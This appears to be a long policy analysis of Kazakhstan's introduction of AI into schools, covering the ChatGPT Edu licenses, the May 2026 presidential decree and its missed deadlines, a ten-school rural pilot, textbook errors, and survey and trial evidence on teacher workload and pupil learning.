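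Other projects do bring AI into the teaching of other subjects. The ten small schools in the rural pilot are testing AI tools in fourth-grade mathematics and native-language lessons, among others, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI Education*. The ministry launched "Day of AI Qazaqstan" with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2026. The project aims to teach every pupil about how AI works, its risks and the responsibilities of using it, and also introduces a new format for teaching subjects such as physics and biology, according to the Ministry of Education's *"Day of AI Qazaqstan" Initiative Launched in Secondary Education* (2026).

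Pupils don't get ChatGPT Edu licenses, so it is unclear how they will access AI for the practical work in grades 5 to 9. In grades 1 to 7, they also have to hand in their smartphones or leave them in their bags during lessons, the newspaper Ak Zhaiyk reports in *ИИ, новые предметы и питание* (2026), although exceptions are possible for lessons that use online platforms. A sixth-grader will therefore usually need a school computer and an AI service that the school allows. Where these aren't available, the teacher could reasonably show her own account on the screen and let the class debate how to word the prompt, although most teachers have no ChatGPT Edu license.

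### Teachers and materials on September 1

The announcements don't create a new post for AI teachers, so the people who already taught the two subjects will presumably teach the content. For informatics teachers, machine learning may be an extension of what they know. Teaching it will be harder in small rural schools, where one person may cover several subjects. The AI courses most teachers have taken deal mainly with using AI to prepare lessons, and are little help in explaining neural networks to 16-year-olds.

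The official guidance has a similar gap. In March 2026 the National Academy of Education issued recommendations that treat AI as a tool for analysis, preparing lessons and adapting materials, and leave grades, the choice of content and final decisions to the teacher, according to *What Educators Should Consider When Using AI* (2026). In August the ministry was working on further guidance about using AI effectively and safely in teaching. Both documents are about teaching with AI, but teachers of the renamed subjects also need sample lessons, data sets for pupils to work on, and examples of good and bad answers.

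On August 8, just over three weeks before lessons began, Kazakhstanskaya Pravda reported that the program was still in the final stage of approval. A publisher can draft a textbook from an unapproved program, but printing hundreds of thousands of copies would be risky. Most pupils probably started the year with an older informatics textbook, and their teachers had to find or write the AI tasks themselves. On September 1, Ak Zhaiyk mentioned that the year's changes affected textbooks but gave no details.

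In Tengrinews.kz's *Kazakhstan's schoolchildren will be taught how to use AI*, Ruslan Karatabanov, a vice president of the National Academy, announced a new educational standard that schools would both introduce and scale up in 2026. This schedule leaves little time to correct problems between the introduction and the wider rollout.

The ministry says that schools tried out the updated programs in 2025–26 and that experts assessed them positively, but its summary doesn't include the results. The ministry's Order No. 200 of September 2, 2025, lists schools, including Gymnasium No. 6 in Semey, for a trial of new primary and lower-secondary programs. If this is the trial the ministry means, it covered grades 1 to 9 and left out the most technical content, which is taught in grades 10 and 11.

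Four days before the start of term, Shpakov wrote that it was still unclear how big a part AI would play in ordinary lessons. The ministry could clarify this fairly easily by publishing the full list of goals, with the number of lessons and the materials for each.

### Errors in the textbooks

A ministry review found about 700 errors, including outdated information and factual mistakes, in existing school materials from several publishers across 16 subjects (Pokidaev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Tests AI After Finding 700 Errors in School Textbooks*). An eleventh-grade history textbook, last updated in 2024, still calls the capital Nur-Sultan, although the city became Astana again in September 2022. Suleimenova, the education minister, said the publisher would reissue the book next year.

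The total averages about 44 errors per subject. It is impossible to tell whether this is a lot without knowing how many books and pages the reviewers read, and a misprint matters less than an invented event. In August, Tokayev criticized history materials for describing invented heroes. Some errors had survived an earlier round of corrections, which is more worrying than the total. The state had spent money on that round, so the ministry has referred the matter to financial investigators. Publishers now have to correct and reissue the books at their own expense.

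These errors also make the new AI goals harder to teach. A pupil who has learned to check a chatbot's answers will often turn to the textbook. If she asks a chatbot for the capital and checks its answer in that history book, she will mark a correct answer as wrong. She needs to compare several sources and look at their dates, and teachers may find the Nur-Sultan page a good exercise for this.

The ministry hopes AI can help with the textbooks too. Forty schools, about 0.5% of the total, are trying AI-oqulyq (*oqulyq* is Kazakh for "textbook"), a platform that puts school textbooks in one place and adds AI tools for working with them. Pokidaev writes that the pilot will test whether the technology can keep similar mistakes out of classrooms, but reports no results yet. From his description, the platform seems better suited to reading textbooks than to checking them before printing. He notes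 that experts would still have to review the books because AI also makes factual mistakes.

Today's models should be good at finding an old name for the capital or two dates that contradict each other. They may be much less reliable on the lives of minor figures in Kazakh history, since their scores on Kazakh culture and traditions give reason for caution. The ministry could already test this by running a model on the uncorrected editions, counting how many of the 700 known errors it catches, and having historians and other specialists review everything else it flags.

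## The May 2026 decree, the pilot schools and the missed deadlines

In a decree on May 12, 2026, President Tokayev set a deadline for national standards on using AI in schools. They were due by September 1, the day pupils began the renamed AI subjects. That left 16 weeks, most of them in the summer holidays. The official summary, gov.kz's *The Head of State has signed the Decree*, consists mostly of tasks for the government, with deadlines from June 1 to September 1.

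### What the decree requires

By June 1 the government had to propose a school pilot project that it could later extend. The decree also requires the government to carry out the recommendations of Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who once ran Google's business in China and now sits on Tokayev's AI council. The stated aim is to narrow the gap in quality between urban and rural schools.

The action plan for 2026–2029 was due on July 1. It had to cover personalized learning (software that adjusts tasks to each child's progress), digital infrastructure, teacher training and the protection of pupils' personal data. The pilot schools needed their equipment, including stable high-speed internet, by August 1. Pokidaev adds that the regions needed matching plans by the same date.

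The national standards and a plan for teachers' continuing professional development were due on September 1. The decree describes AI as an additional tool that must not undermine or replace the teacher's professional role.

The government had to design the pilot by June and equip the schools by August, but the standards for the pilot were due only on the day it started. If the standards had limited what data a learning platform may keep, for example, the developers would have had to change a platform that children were already using. Teachers would also have had no time to read the standards before their first lesson.

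### What the standards have to settle

The standards should cover AI-generated teaching materials, assessment and academic integrity, according to Pokidaev. The decree also calls for stronger protection of pupils' data.

The main practical question about teaching materials is who is responsible for mistakes. A teacher who makes a worksheet with ChatGPT can check it before her own class uses it. If the regional authority sends the same worksheet to 200 schools, one wrong formula reaches thousands of pupils. The standards could require a second specialist to check any material used in more than one classroom.

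The ministry already requires teachers to give the final grade themselves, but pupils may also use AI to do the work that teachers grade. In grades 2 to 4, assignments that take a whole lesson at the end of each section have replaced the tests that the ministry abolished, Ak Zhaiyk reports. A teacher can see whether a child uses a chatbot during that lesson but not during homework, so a rule that works in class may be impossible to enforce at home.

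Kazakhstan needs national rules on academic integrity because regions have started to make their own. Almaty planned to officially allow pupils to use AI in school, according to the newspaper Vremya's *Не подсказка, а инструмент* ("Not a crib but a tool", Тихонова, 2026). Using a chatbot to outline an essay could then be allowed in Almaty but count as cheating in a village 50 kilometers away.

Data protection becomes harder when pupils use AI themselves. A learning platform can record every wrong answer a child gives, far more than a teacher would normally type into ChatGPT. The standards would have to specify who may see these records and when the school must delete them.

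Kazakhstan already had "national standards" for AI in education before the decree. *Kazakhstan Approves National Standards for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026) describes a joint order by Madiyev and Gani Beisembayev, then the education minister, approving a conceptual framework for schools and colleges for 2025–2029. The framework drew on recommendations from UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union, and Beisembayev said all key decisions would remain with people, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Establishes National Standards for Artificial Intelligence in Education*.

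The framework in the joint order is separate from the standards in the decree, though the April 2026 date on that article makes them easy to confuse. The order is older than the article, since Madiyev signed it as head of the ministry that preceded the AI ministry. A framework like this usually sets out principles, and it probably left the practical questions unanswered, since Tokayev ordered new standards in May.

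### Tokayev's criticism in August

At the teachers' conference on August 26, Tokayev said the government had not properly ensured the decree's implementation before the new school year and called this "a major shortcoming." He also asked for the reason, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda, and said such a failure was unacceptable when technology was developing so fast. He called for urgent measures to organize how children and teachers use AI.

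He had made a similar demand at the same conference in August 2025, when he instructed officials to speed up the introduction of AI into teaching, as reported in Tengrinews' *Tokayev instructed to accelerate the introduction of AI into the educational process*.

Tokayev did not specify which targets the government had missed. The table shows what is known about each one.

| Deadline | Task | Known outcome | Source |
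|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Proposals for a pilot | Date of submission unknown; pilot began September 1 | Astana TV |
| July 1 | Action plan for 2026–2029 | In place by August 18 | Prime Minister of Kazakhstan |
| August 1 | Equipment and internet for pilot schools | Date of completion unknown; online lessons began September 1 | Astana TV |
| August 1 | Regional plans | Almaty's still awaiting approval on July 29 | Vremya |
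| September 1 | National standards | No known announcement by early December | not applicable |
| September 1 | Teacher development plan | No known announcement by early December | not applicable |

The standards were probably his main concern, although they were not due for another six days. In the same speech he was still asking for a school version of the universities' standard, which suggests that no finished text was ready to sign.

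The regional plans may have been another problem. Three days before they were due, Almaty's education department promised only that its plan would be ready by the start of the school year, possibly a month late. Almaty is the country's largest city, and the department says all 227 of its state schools have high-speed internet. Regions with fewer resources may well have been further behind.

The universities' standard would be a useful starting point, but most university students are adults, so a school standard also has to cover parental consent and the age at which a child may use a chatbot alone.

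As of early December, the government does not seem to have announced the school standards. It may have approved them with little publicity, but teachers can't follow standards they don't know about. The decree doesn't set a minimum age, and it is not known whether the standards will. For now, teachers have the National Academy of Education's recommendations from March, the requirement to give final grades themselves and the limits on smartphones, but none of these specifies whether an 11-year-old may use ChatGPT for homework.

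### The pilot in ten small schools

The pilot did start on time. Madiyev opened the first lesson on September 1 in ten small schools, five in the Pavlodar region and five in Kyzylorda. Experienced teachers in Astana give lessons live from a studio at the Orleu training center, and pupils join through a new national platform. A local teacher stays with the class and combines the online lesson with ordinary teaching, according to Astana TV.

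Kazakhstanskaya Pravda describes the Pavlodar schools in *Равные возможности с помощью ИИ* ("Equal opportunities with the help of AI", Бескорсая, 2026). They are in the villages of Tlektes, Sychevka, Birlik, Kyzylkak and Moiseyevka, and together have 298 pupils in grades 1 to 9. The pilot begins with grade 4, which has only 19 pupils across the five schools, and the region plans to add grades 5 to 9 gradually. If the Kyzylorda schools are similar, about 40 children nationwide are taking part in the first stage.

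Such schools often lack teachers for particular subjects. Where one teacher takes several grades at once, the fourth-graders could follow a live lesson from Astana while she works with the younger children. New buildings do less to solve the teacher shortage. According to Азнабакиева (2026), in *В этом году в Казахстане построят еще 49 сельских школ*, Kazakhstan opened 511 rural schools between 2019 and 2026. These schools still have to find teachers for subjects such as mathematics.

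The pilot covers mathematics, native language, and digital literacy and AI. Besides the live lessons, the platform has digital textbooks, practice exercises and AI tools that explain material and set tasks at different levels. When a child makes a mistake, the software should identify the gap in her knowledge and return to the topic she missed. For example, a pupil who calculates 306 × 4 as 144 instead of 1,224 has probably ignored the zero and multiplied 36 by 4, so she needs practice with place value more than with multiplication.

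Teachers also get help with planning. Yelnar Utyubaev, who heads the information technology center of Pavlodar's education department, explained the platform to the newspaper, which reports that creating a lesson plan or a set of worksheets should take two or three minutes and that routine paperwork should fall by up to 40%. Both figures are forecasts from the first days of the school year, and the two or three minutes probably don't include checking the plan.

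All of the work takes place on school equipment, so families don't need to own a computer. This is sensible for a project that aims to reduce inequality. Pupils can stay after lessons to do homework in the computer room.

Live video needs a reliable connection, and the local teacher has to take over whenever it fails. Neither the ministry nor the regions have published connection speeds for the ten schools. Nationally, 7,917 of 8,042 schools had internet access in August 2025, 4,663 of them by fiber and the other 3,254 by other means, according to primeminister.kz's *As part of the President’s instruction on digitalization*. Many of the schools without fiber are probably rural, so adequate connections may be much harder to provide for all 2,600 small schools than for the first ten.

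Teachers in the pilot attended a course in Astana from August 21 to 25, where they practiced with the platform and learned to teach alongside a colleague who appears on a screen. They then had less than a week before term started.

The AI ministry is running the pilot with the Ministry of Education and two companies, Q.AI and 01.AI. Lee, the adviser whose recommendations the decree told the government to follow, founded 01.AI, a Chinese developer of AI models. Governments often hire their advisers, and nothing published suggests that anyone broke a rule, but his tie to the project is a good reason to have somebody else evaluate the results.

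ChatGPT Edu is only a small part of these descriptions. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda names it among the text-generating models that the Pavlodar schools expect to use, along with adaptive mathematics tools and speech recognition for language lessons. Teachers with licenses could use it to prepare materials, but pupils are less likely to use it because they don't get licenses. A platform that uses an OpenAI model would normally connect to it through OpenAI's separate service for software developers.

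### How the pilot will expand, and how anyone will know if it works

Pokidaev reported that officials planned to expand the pilot to 50 schools in November 2026 and add another 300 in January 2027. Suleimenova, the education minister, gave longer-term targets of 500 schools and then, by 2029, all 2,600 small schools. Silk Way TV reported that the government has already selected 500 schools for a three-year pilot, so these figures are compatible if the first 350 or so are among them.

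As with the standards, no one seems to have announced that the November expansion took place. The government may have added schools without publicizing it, or postponed the expansion. A delay would be easy to defend, because two months is too short to tell whether fourth-graders have learned more mathematics.

The AI ministry says it will use learning results and feedback from teachers and pupils to improve the platform, and then extend it to other regions, Ak Zhaiyk reports. The ministry has not published the tests it will use or the result that would make it stop. The wording suggests that officials have already decided to expand the project and will use the results mainly to adjust the software.

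Even good results from the first ten schools would be difficult to interpret. Each Pavlodar school has about four fourth-graders, so one child's bad day can noticeably change the school's average. The pilot also introduces an experienced teacher from Astana and AI software at the same time. If the pupils improve, the teacher may be the main reason, and the government could get the same benefit from lessons over a good video link, without the AI software.

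The planned expansion would make a better test fairly easy. The ministry could randomly choose which of the 500 schools join next and compare their fourth-graders with those in schools that are still waiting. If schools had as many fourth-graders on average as in Pavlodar, 50 schools would have about 190, enough to detect a large difference. If half of the new schools received only the live lessons and the other half also used the AI tools, the ministry could see what the AI adds.

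### The Kazakh products shown to the president

Tokayev toured an exhibition of Kazakh classroom technology before his August speech, or at least on the same day. He saw WONK, an AI assistant that helps teachers prepare lessons, and part of a third-grade mathematics lesson that used Qalam AI, Beyim.AI, TopIQ and E-OQULYQ, according to 365info.kz's *ИИ-ассистент для учителей и цифровые уроки* (2026). The article, which relies on the president's press service, does not mention ChatGPT Edu.

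WONK is the closest of these to a competitor, with a lesson-planning assistant that does much the same job as ChatGPT Edu. It also has an AI tutor and can draw up a school's timetable, which a general chatbot would do less conveniently. By June 2026, about 20,000 people in 33 institutions were using WONK, including pupils, parents and administrators as well as teachers, according to Qazinform's *Казахстанские школы тестируют ИИ на практике* (2026). Some were in rural schools in the Turkistan and Kyzylorda regions.

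The other four products appeared in a lesson for children, so they complement ChatGPT Edu more than they compete with it. The reports don't identify the AI models used by any of the five products. Some may run on models from OpenAI or another foreign company, as many educational products do, so a Kazakh name is weak evidence that a product doesn't depend on foreign technology.

Schools also use foreign products outside the national agreement. Almaty's education department says that more than 200,000 pupils, teachers and others in its schools use AI platforms, including Google's Gemini and NotebookLM and the design tool Canva. That is more people than the original agreement with OpenAI covers in the whole country, although the department doesn't say how often they use the platforms. The standards therefore need to apply to AI tools in general, because rules written only for ChatGPT Edu would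 miss much of what pupils and teachers already do.

### Minimum ages in other countries' policies

UNESCO recommends a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI independently. Kazakh pupils usually reach that age in grade 7 or 8, but the new curriculum introduces prompt writing at some point in grades 5 to 9, and pupils in the rural pilot are only nine or ten. This does not necessarily conflict with UNESCO's advice, because a child using a school platform with a teacher beside her isn't working independently. It is less clear whether homework done in the computer room after lessons counts as independent use.

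Other governments have been more cautious. Norway restricts generative AI for younger pupils because of concerns about basic skills, according to Pokidaev's article. In September 2026, Russia's education ministry recommended that pupils in grades 1 to 4 not use AI services on their own and that no pupil use AI in interim or final assessments, according to Life.ru's *Минпросвещения РФ определило правила использования ИИ учениками* (2026).

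According to *Критическое мышление, безопасность, ответственность* in Rossiyskaya Gazeta (Агранович, 2026), the Russian recommendations still encourage teachers to use AI for tests, presentations and adapted materials, and leave final decisions to them. Kazakhstan's approach is similar on these points. However, the Russian recommendations prioritize services built on Russian models, while Kazakhstan has relied on American and Chinese companies for its two largest projects.

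The case for restrictions is strongest in the early grades. Children learn to write a paragraph by writing many bad ones, and a chatbot that writes a good one for them takes away that practice. Young children also know too little to notice when a confident-sounding answer is wrong. An age limit is easy for parents and teachers to understand, though a determined child can get around it at home.

Kazakhstan's reasons for starting early concern rural schools and future jobs. A fourth-grader in Moiseyevka may otherwise get only half of a teacher's attention, so a tool that would add little in a well-staffed city school could help her considerably. Tokayev also wants young people, including those in villages, to use digital tools to earn a regular income. This is a better argument for teaching AI to teenagers than to nine-year-olds, who have plenty of time to learn it before they look for work.

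The software's design matters as much as the pupil's age. A program that finds the mistake in 306 × 4 and gives a hint makes the child do the calculation again, while a general chatbot will usually give the answer if asked. The standards could set 13 as the minimum age for using general chatbots alone and let younger pupils use approved learning programs with an adult in the room. The pilot's lessons would already meet that rule, but the after-school sessions would need an adult supervisor.

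## How much teachers use it and what is known about its effects

In its only published usage figures for Kazakhstan, OpenAI reported on May 20, 2026, that 44,000 active educators had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month and that 9 in 10 of the educators surveyed called ChatGPT Edu useful for work. There is no comparable evidence on whether it has shortened teachers' working week or helped their pupils learn, so most evidence about its effects comes from other countries.

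### What the May figures show

The 44,000 active educators equal about 27% of the 165,000 licenses in the original agreement. The share among people who had licenses may have been higher, but OpenAI doesn't say which month it counted or how many people had licenses by then. Institutions had received the Ministry of Education's 100,000 licenses by March, but an institution can hold a license for weeks before a teacher activates it.

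The share changes a lot with the comparison:

| Compared with | Number | 44,000 as a share | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses in the agreement | 165,000 | 27% | The Astana Times |
| Licenses for kindergartens, schools and colleges | 100,000 | 44%, if no university staff were active yet | El.kz |
| Educators who had completed AI-readiness training | over 84,000 | at most 52% | OpenAI |
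| Staff at all levels of education | about 582,000 | 8% | Prime Minister of Kazakhstan; Bureau of National Statistics |

The third row doesn't mean that half of the trained educators used the tool, since some active users may have skipped the training.

OpenAI doesn't define "active" either. Software companies often count anyone who used a product at least once in the period as active. By that definition, the 44,000 would include any teacher who asked one question and never came back.

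Prompt counts give a better idea of how much educators used ChatGPT. Active educators averaged 34 prompts each, or between one and two per working day. Preparing the grade 7 density lesson might take five prompts, one for the plan and four to simplify a worksheet, add a question, correct the marking criteria and translate the result. At that rate, 34 prompts would cover about seven lessons, or roughly one in ten for a teacher who gives 18 lessons a week (more than 70 a month). This is only a rough estimate, because a teacher can also ask for a whole week's plans in one prompt.

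Use probably varies widely from person to person. If a tenth of the users sent half of the prompts, those 4,400 people would have sent about 170 each and everyone else about 19. A few thousand people would then be using ChatGPT as part of their daily routine, and the rest only occasionally.

First-month figures can also overstate or understate later use, because some people try a new tool for a week and drop it, while others wait until a colleague shows them how it works. Neither OpenAI nor the ministries seem to have published a later count showing which was more common. Freedom's statement in August and Tokayev's in November, which Гринько reported, were about access, not use.

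The most useful new figure would be the number of people who used ChatGPT Edu at least weekly for a whole term, with separate figures for schools and universities. OpenAI could presumably produce it from the same records as the May figures.

The survey result is harder to use than the counts because OpenAI doesn't say how many people responded, how it chose them or what it asked. People who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it, and a teacher who got one good quiz out of ChatGPT could honestly agree that it was "useful for work". If OpenAI surveyed only active users and the respondents were typical of them, about 40,000 people found the tool useful, which is 24% of the planned licenses. The views of people who had a license but didn't use it would be more informative.

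### How many teachers use AI of any kind

Many more teachers use AI than use ChatGPT Edu, if a survey from the first half of 2026 is roughly right. It covered 7,223 teachers in all 20 regions, according to an article in Kazakhstanskaya Pravda by Sholpan Karinova, a secretary of the ruling party, Amanat. Of these teachers, 47.9% used AI tools to plan lessons, and 45.7% turned to them, as well as to colleagues, for ideas and professional support.

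If the 47.9% held across the country's 406,000 school teachers, that would be about 194,000 people. The Ministry of Education had 100,000 licenses at the time and shared them with kindergartens and colleges, so at least half of these teachers must have been using something else, such as a free account. For them, ChatGPT Edu mostly means switching accounts. Switching can still be valuable because OpenAI doesn't train its models on Edu conversations by default, but it would add less to the use of AI in schools than the number of licenses suggests.

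The teachers also had worries about pupils:

- 61.5% were concerned that pupils would become less independent.
- 58% were concerned about weaker critical thinking.
- 54.2% saw a risk to academic honesty.

Almost half of the teachers surveyed said it was difficult to tell whether a pupil had used AI for an assignment. More than 41% said they most wanted further training in AI, the most common choice. By June, the ministry had reported that over 350,000 teachers had completed AI training, so either many of them still wanted more or many of the survey's respondents had not taken a course.

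Karinova writes that teachers who actively use AI are much more likely to set tasks at several levels of difficulty, and she concludes that the technology lets them pay more attention to each child. This may be true, but the survey can't show it, because conscientious teachers might both try new software and vary their worksheets, and they might have varied them before ChatGPT existed. Between 71% and 77% of teachers in every experience group said they regularly adapted tasks, whether or not they used AI.

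It is unclear who ran the survey and how they chose the teachers. With 7,223 respondents, chance alone would move a result by only about one percentage point, but a biased selection could move it much further. If school heads passed on a link to an online form, for example, teachers who were comfortable with computers would have been more likely to fill it in. The finding that over 93% were ready to use new methods also calls for some caution, because few teachers would say in an official survey that they weren't. Karinova's party backs the president's program, and she argues in her article that state policy meets a real demand from teachers. The article's figures on teachers' worries support that argument less, which makes them a little more credible.

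*Teachers' Digital Practices* (Amrin, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods much more fully, but its survey is small. The researchers found their 103 respondents, mostly in the North Kazakhstan and Zhambyl regions, by snowball sampling, where participants recruit others they know. School psychologists were the largest group. The journal received the article in August 2025, before the memorandum, so none of the answers can be about the licenses.

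About 63 of the respondents who knew about AI tools (64.3%) used them at work. They named ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, the translation service DeepL and the design tool Canva, among others. More than half said they had difficulties, most commonly having to pay for a subscription. ChatGPT Edu removes that obstacle for those who get a license. This is some of the better evidence that free licenses meet a need, although it comes from very few people.

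The results by age are only weak evidence that older teachers use AI less for lesson planning. The figure is 4.5% for teachers aged 53 to 63 and about 20% for younger ones. But these must be shares of answers rather than of teachers, because the percentages in each age group add up to 100 even though people could choose several answers. In the oldest group, 4.5% seems to be a single answer out of 22. However, Moldashev and Sakhimbekov (2025), whom Amrin and colleagues cite, found that teachers aged 20 to 39 were significantly more active in adopting AI.

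Amrin and colleagues found little hostility to AI. Only 3.1% of respondents who knew about AI had a negative view of pupils using it, and 11.8% feared it would weaken the teacher's role. These results are consistent with the larger survey, since a teacher can approve of pupils using AI and still worry that they will stop thinking for themselves.

The available estimates of use are too different to form a trend:

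| Survey | Respondents | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abykanova and colleagues, 2023 | 114 | 31%, for educational purposes | Amrin and colleagues |
| Amrin and colleagues, by August 2025 | 103 | 61%, at work | Amrin and colleagues |
| Survey described by Karinova, June 2026 | 7,223 | 47.9%, for lesson planning | Kazakhstanskaya Pravda |

It is very unlikely that use doubled and then fell, as the table suggests when read from top to bottom. More people will say yes to using AI "at work" than to using it to plan lessons, because work also includes writing reports and looking for pictures.

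### Studies of workload and learning in Kazakhstan

Kazakh researchers have studied workload and learning, but there doesn't seem to be a published study of how ChatGPT Edu affects either. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Ease the Routine Workload* (Karimova, Sarzhanova and Salkenova, 2025) covers foreign-language teachers' routine tasks and how much they use AI, but it was published before the licenses for schools arrived.

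The studies that come closest to measuring learning are about university students. Путинцева (2026), in *Влияние ИИ-инструментов на образовательные привычки* ("The influence of AI tools on study habits"), surveyed 88 people and found that they used ChatGPT widely, mainly to check their language. She also asked how it affected their motivation, independence and academic honesty. Students can report their habits fairly well but are poor judges of whether they would have learned more without the tool. Karsybayeva, Izmagambetova and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Cognitive Skills Development in Future Teachers*, studied trainee teachers, who are still students and mostly fall outside the license program.

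*Stakeholders' perception of AI use in Kazakhstan's secondary schools*, a Nazarbayev University thesis by Medeuov, Mukhametkaliyev and Tulekbayeva (2026), found a gap between national policy and what schools do. The problems they identified included dishonesty, reliance on the technology, privacy and the lack of defined standards. In August, Tokayev made a similar complaint about the missing standards. The thesis is about how people see AI in schools, so it can show where a policy is failing but can't measure what pupils learn.

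In *AI in Kazakhstan education system*, Mustafina, Bykov and colleagues argue that most research on AI in education is hypothetical or based on local experience, and that far fewer studies use large samples. They propose a national framework that would include monitoring of learning outcomes. In a review of earlier research, Amrin and colleagues repeat a claim that adaptive systems can raise test scores by 62% and lower anxiety by 20%. Such percentages can't be interpreted without knowing what test was used and what the comparison pupils were doing.

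### How much time AI saves teachers

The largest claim from OpenAI's country program comes from Slovakia, where OpenAI says more than 9 in 10 educators in an early university survey reported higher productivity and savings of around five hours a week. OpenAI's *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025) makes a vaguer claim about American school teachers, that those who use AI weekly report saving hours each week. The same announcement offers verified American school teachers a free, secure workspace until June 2027.

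All of these savings are self-reported. To estimate them, a teacher has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and she may remember the worksheet that took two minutes but forget the one she had to rewrite. People can even believe AI saved them time when it slowed them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI*, the American research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Current tools are far better at programming, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to measure time instead of asking people to estimate what they saved.

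The best trial of ChatGPT for lesson planning took place in England. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools, published it in 2024 as *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*. Researchers randomly assigned 259 science teachers, who taught pupils aged 11 to 13 in 68 secondary schools, to two groups. One group planned lessons with ChatGPT and a short guide to using it, and the other agreed not to use generative AI.

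Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning for these classes, about 25 minutes (31%) less than the 81.5 minutes the others spent. The researchers formed the groups at random, so keener or faster teachers should have been about equally common in both. A panel of specialists compared samples of the materials without knowing which group had made them, and found no clear difference in quality.

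The English trial's 25 minutes and the Slovak survey's five hours don't measure the same thing. The trial covered planning in one subject for two year groups, while the survey was about university work in general. If the 31% saving held for all planning, a teacher who spends five hours a week on it would save about an hour and a half. The models have also improved considerably since 2024, so teachers may need to correct their output less.

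Some differences would reduce the saving in Kazakhstan. The teachers in England worked in a language that ChatGPT writes very well. A teacher who saves 25 minutes on a worksheet in Kazakh but spends 15 making the sentences sound natural saves only 10. ChatGPT may also be unable to help with much of the paperwork that Kazakh teachers complain about, for example if they have to enter the same data in two systems by hand. But a rural teacher who prepares lessons in several subjects has more planning to save time on than a science teacher in England.

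The cost of each hour saved depends as much on how many license holders use the service as on how much time each user saves. At Stanford's rate of $15 a month, a license costs $180 a year. Saving 25 minutes a week over 34 school weeks adds up to about 14 hours, so each hour saved would cost around $13 if every license holder used the service. If only 44,000 of the 165,000 do, the cost rises to $675 per active user, or about $48 per hour saved. Kazakhstan's sponsor probably pays less than Stanford's rate, and active users may save more than 25 minutes. Even so, the quickest way to improve the return would be to help inactive license holders start, or to give their licenses to colleagues who want them.

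### How AI affects what pupils learn

A trial in Turkey gives some support to the teachers who fear that pupils will become less independent. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved nearly a thousand high school pupils in mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practiced it and took an exam without help. During practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version that gave hints instead of answers and had teachers' notes on common mistakes. The rest had only their books and notes.

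Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Those who used the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The safeguards therefore removed most of the harm but produced no clear gain in learning. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot also didn't notice that they had learned less, which is another reason to be cautious about students' own judgments of their learning.

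The density lesson shows how the harm could occur. A pupil who asks the program whether the 270 g aluminum ball is solid may get the whole solution and copy it. If the program's reply is instead a question about what volume 270 g of solid aluminum would take up, she has to do the division and compare the result with 150 cm³ herself, as she would in an exam a week later.

AI can also be part of a program that clearly helps. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, describes a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot for English with guidance from teachers. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with pupils whom the researchers had not selected for the program, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to a little above the 60th percentile. But the other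 pupils didn't get extra lessons, so some of the gain could have come from the extra time on English with a teacher.

These two trials are among the better ones in a field with few good studies. Stanford University researchers reviewed 1,686 papers and found only 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, which fits the Turkish result, but neither use helped consistently. Averages from so few studies also depend a lot on the subject, the students' ages and the software.

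Kazakh pupils don't get ChatGPT Edu licenses, so the program can't directly cause the harm seen in Turkey. But many pupils can probably use a free chatbot at home, and their teachers have to allow for that when they set homework. A teacher could ask pupils to explain a homework answer at the board, or use her license to prepare hints for the class. Well-designed hints will probably prevent harm to learning more reliably than they improve it.

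Kazakhstan's rollout is closer to a trial in which only the tutors used the AI. Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) tested *Tutor CoPilot*, a program that suggests what online mathematics tutors could ask or explain next, with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils. Pupils whose tutors could use the program were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Among pupils of lower-rated tutors, the difference was 9 points.

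The gain is modest but encouraging, because it shows that an AI tool used by teachers can benefit their pupils. ChatGPT Edu's effect is probably smaller, because Tutor CoPilot gives suggestions during an exercise, when a tutor can act on them immediately, while Kazakh teachers mostly use ChatGPT before or after a lesson for a whole class. The larger effect for weaker tutors may be more useful for policy. If it holds in classrooms, a license would most benefit new teachers and those teaching outside their subject, whom small rural schools have many reasons to rely on. Experienced teachers who already have good materials would gain less.

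### Estonia's study and Kazakhstan's missing one

Estonia has the clearest research plan of any member of Education for Countries. Its AI Leap Foundation runs the national deployment with the education ministry. OpenAI is working with the foundation, the University of Tartu and Stanford to study how AI affects the learning of more than 20,000 students in ordinary classrooms. Laura Kalda, the foundation's chief operating officer, says the research also covers thinking and long-term skills. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings, but its May announcement contained none.

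A sample of 20,000 students is large enough to detect small effects if there is a comparison group. Finding one can be difficult in a national program, because a whole year group may get the tool at once. Comparing heavy and light users has the same problem as Karinova's survey, because the two groups may differ in motivation. Better options include giving some schools a feature a few months before others, or randomly assigning classes to different versions of the tool. OpenAI also has an interest in good results for its own product. The involvement of the two universities makes the study more credible, and publishing the analysis plan before the data are in would help further.

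The Estonian results will be most useful to Kazakhstan if it considers giving accounts to pupils. They will be less relevant to the current program, in which only staff have accounts.

OpenAI says that research in Education for Countries uses its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which should help governments, teachers and the company understand how AI affects learners. The May announcement names Kazakhstan among the countries advancing this research. But it doesn't list the tests in the suite or explain how the suite separates the effect of AI from other influences during the school year, and it reports no results from the suite for any country, including Kazakhstan. If the suite relies on students' own use of ChatGPT, it would have little to record in Kazakhstan, where pupils have no accounts.

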